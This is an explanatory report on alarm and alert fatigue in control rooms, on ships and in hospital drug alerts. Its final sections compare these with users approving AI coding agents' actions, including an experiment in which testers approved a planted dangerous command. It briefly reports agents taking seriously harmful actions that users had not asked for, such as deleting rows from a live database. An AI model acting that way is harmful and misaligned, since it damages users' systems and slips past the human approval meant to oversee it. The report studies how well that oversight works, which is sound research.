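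The table applies this formula to an operator who needs 24 seconds for each alarm.

| Alarms per ten minutes | Share of time spent on alarms | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 8 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 80% | 48 seconds |
| 23 | 92% | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| 24 | 96% | 4 minutes 48 seconds |

The wait doubles between 23 and 24 alarms, and at 25 the queue grows without limit. Real alarms would often wait longer than this, since one fault tends to set off many alarms at once. But an operator who sees that 20 alarms have the same cause can handle them as one problem.

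The limit is much lower when each decision takes longer. A reviewer who needs two minutes to check a request can handle at most five in ten minutes. If four arrive every ten minutes on average, she is busy 80% of the time, and requests wait four minutes on average.

Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge that the experiments measured an upper limit, because the participants had no other duties. Operators usually also monitor the plant, adjust it, talk to colleagues and keep records. If this work takes half of an operator's time and each alarm takes 26 seconds, the operator can handle only 11 alarms in ten minutes. Strobhar and Harvey argue that people who set alarm targets should state how much other work they assume operators have.

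An hour in a simulator is also too short for people to get used to alarms that rarely matter. At Longford, operators had learned over a much longer time that they could run the plant with alarms active. The experiments are not evidence that an operator who can answer 20 alarms in ten minutes would still read them carefully after a year of mostly useless ones.

Speed is a limited measure of how well people respond. Both studies also recorded accuracy, which Uhack found varied with the alarm rate and the display, but their main results concern speed. A quick response to a simulated pipeline alarm may need little judgement. Someone deciding whether an unusual request is safe may have to gather and weigh information, and could make worse decisions long before a queue forms.

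### Alarm rates in practice

Many control rooms exceed the benchmarks even in normal operation. A study of 37 operator consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry research group, found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing. The median was 1.77, so at least half the consoles were within the rate that EEMUA calls manageable. An older HSE survey found an average of five per ten minutes.

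The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher figures from Matrikon, a company that sells alarm-management software. Matrikon's customers may have had worse alarm problems than most. Its daily totals also work out to more alarms per ten minutes than the ten-minute averages it lists, so the figures are only a rough guide.

The cruise ship figures in the table come from *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), a study by two Danish universities and Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships.

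| | Average alarms per ten minutes | Peak alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark | 1 | 10 |
| HSE survey | 5 | 31–50 for most consoles |
| Oil and gas (Matrikon) | 6 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals (Matrikon) | 9 | 180 |
| Power (Matrikon) | 8 | 350 |
| Cruise ships (Schliemann-Haug and colleagues) | 11–18 | 2,401–4,691 |

In Matrikon's figures and on the cruise ships, peak alarm rates exceed their benchmark by a larger factor than average rates exceed theirs. An operator who copes well on an ordinary day may therefore still get far too many alarms during an upset, when a mistake is most likely to be dangerous.

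Lloyd's Register published a fuller analysis in January 2026, covering 11 ships and more than 40 million alarm-related events over 2,000 days. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. Thirty an hour is five every ten minutes, which EEMUA's first guide described as likely to be too demanding.

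All 11 ships exceeded ten alarms in ten minutes at some point, with peaks ranging from 21 to 4,691. At 26 seconds each, 4,691 alarms would take one person almost 34 hours. The figures cover machinery alarms and exclude the separate navigation alarms on the bridge.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues deliberately chose ships with good safety records, so other ships may have even more alarms. Lloyd's Register has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises shipowners on alarm management. But the counts come from the ships' own logs, and two of the ferries met the recommended average. On two of the five ships designed to run without an engineer on watch, more than 60% of nights passed without a machinery alarm. On the other three, the share was between 6% and 17%.

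Many of the alarms had little to do with safety. On one cruise ship, the treatment plant for the spa pool set off 97,215 alarms in a year. An engineer said its alarms sometimes came so fast that operators took turns muting them. On one ship, fixing the most frequent alarms cut the total by almost half.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked 65 ship's officers about the ten alarms they saw most often, and the officers said that only 29% required action. The figure was similar, at 26%, in HSE's 1990s survey of 96 control-room operators on land. Both figures are estimates from memory, and they cover typical alarms rather than the rare ones that warn of disaster.

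Asked about major faults and other demanding situations, 53% of the officers in engine control rooms and 39% of those on the bridge said they always or mostly had to accept alarms before they had time to read and understand them. One bridge officer told the researchers, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe."

On some ships, silencing an alarm can also keep it from sounding again. If a watchkeeper silences the sound but never acknowledges the alarm, the system treats it as still active, so the reading can return to normal and cross the limit again without setting off a new sound. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that crews on one cruise ship left a large number of alarms in this state. A watchkeeper who silences a faulty sensor's alarm may not hear an alarm for a real problem with the same equipment an hour later.

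Researchers observed 42 alarms while a cruise ship left port. The officer silenced 34 of them because they were repeating, irrelevant or illogical. However, Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that the system recorded 106 alarms in that time. The researchers missed the other 64 because several sounded at once, or because the officer had already silenced them and they did not sound again.

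Crews also underestimate how many alarms they receive. On one large cruise ship, the engineering officers guessed 22 an hour, but the log showed an average of 105. Bridge officers estimated 50 to 70 alarms during a passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, but researchers counted 163. Those officers were steering mainly by looking out of the windows, so, like air traffic controllers with a radar screen, they did not have to rely on the alarms.

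Some crews go further and physically bypass alarm circuits, according to Marine Link. The captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships wrote to the researchers that covering the speaker with electrical tape had once been about the only way to make navigation alarms quieter. The captain worried that the bridge team would miss an important alarm and that the noise sometimes kept the person at the wheel from hearing orders.

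The ships' logs show that no crew could have read every alarm during the worst bursts. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power, about 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds, and investigators said this made it hard to find the cause. We can't use the logs to calculate what share of important alarms crews caught, because they don't show how often crews silenced an alarm that mattered.

### How much safety credit an operator's response can earn

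Safety engineers need to estimate how often an operator will fail to respond, because they combine the protection from each safeguard. They describe a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by that probability. For example, a tank might overflow once every ten years without an alarm. If the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, the risk reduction factor is 10, and the tank will overflow once every 100 years.

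HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows companies to claim that an alarm needing an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. These alarms need more training, testing and documentation than ordinary ones. If a company claims a factor above 10, HSE classes the sensor, alarm, operator and equipment together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. The guidance does not give a figure for how reliable the operator is.

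Human Factors 101 explains why the credit is limited. Even if the equipment never fails, the operator can fail at any of the four steps from noticing the alarm to acting on it in time. If an operator succeeds at each step 97% of the time, the chance of succeeding at all four is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, which gives a risk reduction factor of just under 9.

A factor of 10 means a catch rate of 90% in the terms used for drug alerts. That is about twice the rate for the doctors in Seoul and slightly above the 88% of planted images that airport security officers caught. Under the usual rules a company may claim at most 90%, but that limit does not show that operators achieve it. An operator during an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven would probably do much worse.

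A second alarm for the same danger may add little protection if it goes to the same person. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 5% of dangerous situations and misses every alarm then, but otherwise misses one alarm in 20. With one alarm, the operator misses 9.75% of dangers, or about one in 10. An engineer who treated two such alarms as independent would multiply the two miss rates and expect the operator to miss about 1%. But an overloaded operator misses both alarms, so the actual rate would be just over 5%.

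## Can better design keep people's attention?

A second alarm for the same danger does little to help an operator who is already overloaded, so most remedies cut the number of warnings, change how they look or send them to somebody else. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Eighteen dealt with ways to reduce alert fatigue, but only five of the 44 examined patient outcomes. Researchers more often measure the share of alerts that clinicians accept, but that share can rise even if clinicians stop no more dangerous orders than before.

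### Removing low-value alerts

If a hospital stops showing alerts that rarely matter, clinicians waste less time, and a larger share of the remaining alerts is worth reading. Clinicians who notice this may start to read alerts more carefully.

The strongest test took place in Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) set out its design in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. Researchers limited the alerts to drug combinations that carry a high risk in intensive care. Nine units switched to these alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with those that had not.

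The trial covered 9,887 patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. Patients in units with the tailored alerts received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses, compared with 35.6 for the other patients. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction in this rate (margin of error 5% to 18%).

Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones, so the 12% combines the effects of removing poor alerts and adding useful ones. The 12% is also a reduction in risky combinations, few of which injure a patient.

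Removing alerts can raise the acceptance rate while clinicians act on fewer alerts in total. An urban medical centre in the United States stopped showing "intermediate" interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. Clinicians had received 19,217 interaction alerts in the previous five months and accepted 2.1% of them. In the next five months they received 4,461 and accepted 3.9%, so the number of accepted alerts fell from about 400 to about 170. Losing those 230 acceptances did no harm if they would have led only to needless changes, but it put patients at risk if some would have stopped a dangerous order.

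### What a higher threshold hides

Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, 100 of them dangerous, and a hospital can choose between two thresholds for showing an alert.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 200 |
| True problems shown | 90 | 60 |
| True problems hidden | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts shown | 910 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 30% |

The high threshold removes 770 false alerts but misses 30 more dangerous orders. Whether that makes patients safer depends on how much better doctors respond to the alerts that remain. If doctors catch half of the 90 dangerous orders flagged at the low threshold, they stop 45. To stop 45 at the high threshold, they would have to catch 75% of the 60 flagged. Doctors with the 46% catch rate seen in Seoul would have to reach 69%. If doctors catch more than two thirds of the dangerous orders flagged at the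 low threshold, switching to the high threshold means they stop fewer, even if they catch all 60.

A hospital cannot make this calculation from its override rate alone. It needs to estimate the catch rate at both thresholds and look for dangerous orders among those that raised no alert.

People may also be poor judges of which threshold they want. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran an experiment in which 207 people faced a possible $20 loss that they could prevent by paying $5. Participants said how much they would pay for warnings with different rates of false alarms and misses.

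With these stakes, an increase in false alarms costs more than an equal increase in misses when the loss is unlikely. If the chance of a loss is 10%, raising the false alarm rate by ten percentage points costs 45 cents on average, because 90% of cases are safe and each false alarm wastes $5. Raising the miss rate by ten points costs only 15 cents. Misses become the more expensive error when the loss is much larger. If it were $500 instead of $20, the same increase in misses would cost about $5.

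The participants paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. They gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms when the loss was unlikely, and to the cost of misses when it was likely. Ugarov and colleagues think most participants treated the two kinds of error as the same. A hospital that sets its alert thresholds by asking doctors what they prefer may therefore set them poorly, although doctors know much more about the stakes than laboratory participants do.

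Ugarov and colleagues also mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The crew had disabled the general alarm so that false warnings would not wake people at night. Disabling an alarm is the extreme case of raising its threshold, and here it may have added to the number of deaths.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Ranking keeps all the alerts but makes the severe ones look different. A severe alert might appear as a red window that interrupts the doctor's work, and a minor one as a line of text. The doctor can then learn to ignore the minor alerts without learning to ignore the severe ones.

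*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked its alerts, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. People almost never do anything 100% of the time, so the first hospital's software may not have let clinicians override the most severe alerts. If so, the comparison is little help in judging whether ranking holds their attention.

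The evidence across many studies is less favourable. In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) reviewed 39 articles that described an alert's design and how often prescribers accepted it. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the order, not if the prescriber promised to monitor the patient, because doctors often fail to keep that promise. They excluded hard stops. They also excluded studies that changed a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts, because some researchers may have picked out their best results.

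Without those studies, Hussain and colleagues saw no clear gain from ranking alerts by risk, requiring a reason for each override, or adding buttons for common corrections such as a lower dose. They judged this by plotting the acceptance rates, because the studies measured acceptance in too many ways to combine formally. They could easily have missed a modest benefit from ranking.

Doctors respond more to severe alerts. In a year of records covering 50,788 interaction alerts, a higher severity level was associated with 74% higher odds of acceptance. But doctors might have heeded those alerts more often anyway, because the danger was greater.

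*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives recent figures from a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 3,321 of 3,427 prescriptions that raised a mandatory alert (97%), 37,039 of 68,341 that raised a warning (54%) and 517 of 52,146 that raised a reminder (1%). The levels covered different problems, which partly explains the gap between 54% and 1%. But according to the study, some prescriptions also got through because the hospital had downgraded certain alerts to reminders.

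The drawback of ranking is that moving an alert to the bottom level has nearly the same effect as removing it, because a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred protects patients little better than no reminder. The top level also has to stay small. Fewer than 3% of alerts at this hospital were mandatory, but at Milford Haven most alarms had high priority, so operators learned almost nothing from the ranking.

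### Using patient data

Many useless alerts come from rules based only on the names of two drugs. Software that also checks the patient's laboratory results, dose or history can suppress the alert when the danger does not apply. For example, some pairs of drugs raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat, but a patient whose potassium is low can tolerate some increase.

One hospital programmed its software to check recent potassium results before warning about such pairs. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and the acceptance rate rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. But the number of accepted alerts also fell, from about 356 to about 78. Many of the changes clinicians made in response to the earlier alerts may have been unnecessary, but acceptance rates cannot show whether they were.

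Showing the data to clinicians and letting them decide may not work as well. In a six-month randomised trial in primary care, researchers added laboratory results to alerts about potassium. Clinicians accepted 16.4% of 2,140 alerts, and accepted fewer when the alert displayed a low potassium level. They apparently used the result to dismiss alerts, which was sensible, but they still had to read each one.

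A patient's history can also rule out a danger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes software that searches for occasions when a patient took a drug without trouble after somebody had recorded an allergy to it. If a patient has taken penicillin safely since the allergy was recorded, an alert about penicillin is probably false. The software still depends on good records. For example, a nurse may have given the drug with an antihistamine that hid a reaction, and the software would have to link the two doses.

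Other researchers use machine learning to decide which alerts to hide. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. Some models learn how each prescriber usually responds and suppress the alerts that prescriber would override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-hospital studies have shown this is feasible.

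A model trained on clinicians' responses can also learn their mistakes, a risk raised in the penicillin-type study of false allergy alerts. The doctors in Seoul overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. A filter that copied them perfectly would hide those 15, yet its designers could still report a large drop in alerts and excellent agreement with the doctors. To judge such a filter, a hospital needs expert reviewers to read charts from the suppressed cases and determine how many relevant alerts it hides.

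### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can send some alerts to a pharmacist, who checks the patient's record and contacts the doctor only if the problem looks real. In a review by Hussain and colleagues, this was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance. The review compared 15 studies of pop-ups that interrupted prescribers with seven studies of other methods. Four of the seven sent alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers start the check themselves. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.57% from the other methods.

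Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors listen to pharmacists because a phone call from a colleague is more polite than an on-screen alert in red capitals, because doctors already consult pharmacists about drugs, and because pharmacists filter out irrelevant advice.

The filtering alone could produce most of the difference in acceptance rates. Suppose software sends 100 alerts to a pharmacist, who dismisses 70 and calls the doctor about the other 30, and the doctor changes 18 orders. The doctor has accepted 60% of the pharmacist's advice. If the doctor had received all 100 alerts and changed the same 18 orders, the acceptance rate would have been 18%. The pharmacist's filtering usefully spares the doctor 70 interruptions, but it doesn't lead to any more changed orders.

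Someone still has to read the 100 alerts. At nine outpatient pharmacies in one American health system, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024. That is about 1,270 each, or 14 a day when days off are included in the average. Pharmacists may be better placed to judge these alerts, but their training doesn't make them immune to alert fatigue. The four studies also covered areas where a pharmacist's knowledge is especially useful, such as antibiotics and doses for patients with weak kidneys, so the benefit might be smaller for other alerts.

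### Hard stops

A hard stop works even if the doctor has stopped paying attention, because it blocks the order. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one in a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia, using it to prevent doctors from prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause bleeding. Penn Medicine describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient procedure to certify that the patient needed both drugs.

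The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. A response counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

After six months, the university's ethics board halted the trial. Four patients in the hard stop group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed, warfarin for two of them and the antibiotic for the other two. None came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

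At the control group's success rate, clinicians would have stopped about 26 of the 194 orders. The hard stop therefore prevented about 85 more, but caused four known delays in treatment, or one for every 21 extra orders stopped. If fewer than one in 21 of those orders would have caused a serious bleed, the hard stop delayed treatment more often than it prevented a serious bleed. Delays and bleeds are not equally serious, though, and a patient whose urgently needed antibiotic is delayed may be worse off than one with a small bleed.

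The measure of success also makes the hard stop look more effective than it was. The trial counted a success when a clinician gave up and reordered the drug after 15 minutes, or abandoned an order that the patient needed. In the control group, it counted an order as a failure even if a pharmacist called half an hour later and stopped it.

Clinicians in the control group went ahead 86% of the time, even though they could not have grown tired of this alert. The 1,981 clinicians saw it only 342 times in six months, about once for every six clinicians. Either those in the control group had good reasons to go ahead, or they had dismissed so many other alerts that they treated a rare and important one the same way. In both cases, showing them this alert less often would have made no difference.

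Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. When the trial ended, the Philadelphia hospitals kept a system in which a pharmacist calls when both drugs are ordered. About 300 patients a year still received both. Some of them, including certain HIV patients, had good reason to, and blocking the combination outright would have been wrong for them.

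### MedGuard and the effect of volume

A system that rarely interrupts people might hold their attention better. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li studied MedGuard, which warns doctors that a drug may not suit a disease in the patient's record. At a teaching hospital in Taipei in January 2021, it raised 1,409 alerts, equal to 2.67% of outpatient prescriptions. Doctors overrode 545 of them, or 38.7%. In Seoul, software raised an alert for about one order in ten, and doctors overrode 93% of the alerts.

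The two override rates measure different things. In Poly and colleagues' figures for each department, doctors changed the drug after only 72 alerts, about 5%. They accepted another 571 without changing the drug, and the figures do not account for about 220. Some doctors may have corrected the patient's list of diseases instead. But if an override means prescribing the drug despite the alert, the rate could be as high as 95%, slightly above Seoul's.

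The low volume of alerts also did not prevent mistakes, if the reviewers were right. Two of the researchers examined 500 overrides and judged 489 inappropriate. All three researchers list an affiliation with AESOP, the company behind MedGuard, and may have judged its alerts too favorably. One overridden alert was for amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain, prescribed to a woman whose record listed only an irregular heartbeat. Her doctor may have been treating high blood pressure that nobody had entered in the record.

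Even if MedGuard and another system were measured the same way, comparing them would not isolate the effect of alert volume. The alerts would cover different dangers and different patients, and a hospital that shows fewer alerts has usually removed the least reliable ones, which could explain why doctors respond better. The number of alerts was not the main influence within the Taipei hospital, where rheumatologists overrode 85% of their 27 alerts and cardiovascular doctors overrode 32% of their 221.

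Acceptance rates also depend on how they are measured, so a hospital could appear to double its rate just by changing the method. In three studies that Hussain and colleagues found, researchers measured acceptance twice, once from the buttons that prescribers clicked and once from later changes in the chart. The rates were 18% and 47% in one study, 26% and 41% in another, and 40% and 66% in the third.

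Prescribers can also accept a larger share of alerts when there are more of them. One hospital improved the ranking, display and timing of its interaction alerts and made them take account of the patient's condition. Alerts rose from 1,087 in the eight months before the changes to 2,630 in the eight months after, yet prescribers were about four times as likely to accept one. Because the hospital made so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

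To separate the effects of volume and reliability, researchers have to vary each while holding the other constant. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues did this with 45 volunteers in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. Messages from a real power plant scrolled down a screen, and the volunteers classified each as one of four target alarms or as a non-target. When they had time, they also compared pairs of rotated shapes. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets.

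The volunteers detected targets less accurately when messages arrived every second. They did equally well at four and eight seconds, and the share of messages that were targets made no detectable difference. This suggests that speed matters more than the proportion of useless messages, but only for people who have to deal with every message. The volunteers could not choose to ignore messages, whereas people in other experiments ignored unreliable alarms. Each combination of speed and share also had only five volunteers. All three shares were low, and a rise from 10% to 50% might have had an effect.

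### What operators lose when alarms disappear

Stanton and colleagues use this result to argue against blocking alarms that the plant has already triggered. They say that reducing alarms deprives operators of information. A study at a fertiliser plant found that operators took action after only 7% of alarms, but they may have been using the other 93% to follow what the plant was doing. For example, an alarm showing that a pump has stopped may need no response, yet it can explain why a tank is filling.

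Stanton and colleagues' best evidence comes from a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita, who tested a control room display that suppressed 80% of alarms and coloured the rest by importance. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than those with a conventional display. Sanquist and Fujita thought the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues interpret them as extra work, because operators had to search for information the alarms would have given them. In an earlier test, a logical alarm reduction system also failed to improve operators' performance.

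Two studies from the 1980s are weak support for a general rule, and Sanquist and Fujita's display changed the colours as well as the number of alarms. Stanton and colleagues' own experiment also shows that people miss more when messages come too fast, so reducing a rate of one message per second should help. Stanton and colleagues accept that large numbers of alarms cause trouble on a scrolling list, but they would prefer to define alarms more carefully from the start and lay them out so that operators can see a pattern across the plant.

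The objection applies less to prescribing. A drug interaction alert usually repeats a general fact about the drugs, and hiding it does not leave the doctor uninformed about the patient. A system can also stop interrupting people but keep the information available. However, only one of the articles that Hussain and colleagues reviewed described a design that let a prescriber dismiss an alert and look it up again later.

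### Repairing the source of alarms

Repairing a faulty sensor reduces the number of alarms without hiding any real problem, so it avoids the trade-off involved in choosing a threshold. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) recommends modest engineering work of this kind. In a pilot on a large cruise ship, its researchers identified the ten most frequent alarms over six months and worked with the crew to address their causes.

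On one cruise ship, alarms fell by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 alarms in six months, according to Lloyd's Register. Information gathered on board then helped to eliminate another 121,600. According to Marine Link, the total reduction was almost 50% over six months, without new technology or a major redesign. On another cruise ship, the same approach showed that alarms could be cut by 32% within seven days.

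A few repairs can achieve this much because a ship's ten most frequent alarms made up, on average, nearly 39% of its total. Many came from badly installed or configured equipment, poorly tuned processes or broken instruments. The crew could fix most of these problems without the manufacturer, but needed time, money and determined managers.

The alarm load was still heavy. The first week's figures imply that the ship had about 485,000 alarms in six months, or 110 an hour. The pilot would have reduced that to about 60 an hour, twice the recommended limit of 30. Lloyd's Register counted alarms rather than responses, so the pilot does not show whether the crew answered the remaining alarms sooner or caught more real faults.

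The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that removing alarms or changing their settings before fixing the process "could mask underlying issues". For example, a badly tuned valve might make the pressure in a pipe swing back and forth across its alarm limit. If an engineer raises the limit, the alarm stops, but the pressure still swings and the crew will hear nothing until it swings further.

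Hospital alerts need repairs too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes alerts that misfire because of faulty logic, incorrect medical content or a clash with another alert. An alert can also start to misfire after a software update or a change in medical advice. If doctors override such an alert 95% of the time, a hospital might switch it off, when correcting the rule would keep the warning for patients who need it. With the outdated blood-thinner alerts, for example, a shorter look-back period would remove many of the false ones while still warning about patients who were taking both drugs.

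## Do people approving AI agents' actions show the same pattern?

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before they act, so their users answer requests similar to escalations many times a day.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, decides it needs to install a package, and shows an approval prompt with the command it wants to run. It then waits for the user to allow or refuse the command. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and may need permission to do something outside it. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of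 action for the whole session.

A drug alert appears when a rule finds a possible problem with an order the doctor chose. An approval prompt usually appears because of the type of action the agent chose, whether or not anything looks wrong. The user may not know what the action does or why the agent chose it. Approving a prompt is equivalent to overriding an alert, because the action goes ahead. But a doctor can ignore a passive alert and carry on, whereas an agent stops working if nobody answers its prompt.

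### Prompts and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% the company gave in March. The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The two figures may also cover different users or different kinds of prompt.

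Both figures leave out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI noticed that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites the same usage data to show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may now be watching the work instead of answering prompts.

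Like a 90% override rate, a 97% approval rate for commands does not show whether the few that users refused were the dangerous ones. Anthropic thinks the rate suggests that many users click through reflexively, and contrasts it with the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 39% of which users reject.

The contrast shows that users are willing to say no. It is weaker evidence that they don't read commands, because people have more reasons to reject a plan, which can be safe and still solve the wrong problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, 54% when it chooses a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, a user who reads everything carefully will produce the same gap that Anthropic found.

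Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with richer descriptions. A user who reads both a command and a plan may find something to object to only in the plan.

Some users admit to approving requests by reflex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

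In the same survey, 76.6% also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A user who approves routine commands with little scrutiny but stops to check the dangerous ones could approve 97% of prompts and still protect the computer well.

The 203 developers' answers give less reason to expect this. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review, and 21% said they often do so when the agent asks to read passwords or other sensitive files. The 64% share varied little between developers who carefully review most of the code an agent writes (61%) and the rest (67%). It was higher among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had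 used agents. These figures are self-reported, so they don't measure how many dangerous commands the developers would have caught.

### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic directly measured whether people approve dangerous commands from an AI agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

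The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time (143 times), give or take about two percentage points. This command was unsafe, so the fact that most commands are safe can't explain the result. The doctors in Seoul did better, catching 46% of relevant alerts. The testers' rate is closer to that of the control group in the Philadelphia trial, where doctors held back from a dangerous drug combination 13.5% of the time, though some of those who went ahead had good reasons.

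The test environment probably made the testers less careful. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Under the rule that an alarm is worth answering when *q* > *C*/*L*, a person who stands to lose nothing has no reason to spend even a second on a prompt. A tester who approved the deletion of files in a made-up project may therefore have understood the command. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

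People also approve harmful actions when the stakes are real. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. But flagged sessions are not typical, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users refused, so we can't use this figure to calculate how often users catch them.

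### Whether the testers got tired

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, and Ray and colleagues want hospitals to measure this kind of fall from a baseline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people.

Testers who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't, because people who approve without reading get through prompts faster. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 30% of dangerous commands, the other half are hasty and catch 3%, and nobody tires. An early group with equal numbers of both would catch 16.5%. If nine in ten people in the late group are hasty, that group would catch 5.7%. These rates almost exactly match Anthropic's result, so a change in who is being tested could produce it without any fatigue.

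Anthropic does not report how it chose when to plant the command, or how many testers were in each group. If the late group had 100 people, five caught the command, and the margin of error puts the true rate between about 2% and 11%, still below the early rate. If it had only 20, one caught it, and the true rate could be as high as 25%. A better test would plant several commands at random points in each person's session and compare that person's early and late answers.

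Even if the whole decline came from fatigue, it would explain few of the misses. Had the testers caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses. They would have missed the other 874 even at their early rate, when they had seen relatively few prompts. They may have arrived with habits from their own work, where they had already clicked through thousands of prompts, but the experiment did not measure that.

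Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with its own automated check, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. Its announcement does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, still wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

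### Whether people can recognise a dangerous command

Nobody else has published a replication of the experiment, but independent researchers have tested parts of the explanation. One question is whether the testers knew which commands were dangerous. A browser game by the developer Alex Wauters, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, suggests that people often do know when they are looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

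Players caught about two thirds of the threats and missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company also considered clearly dangerous.

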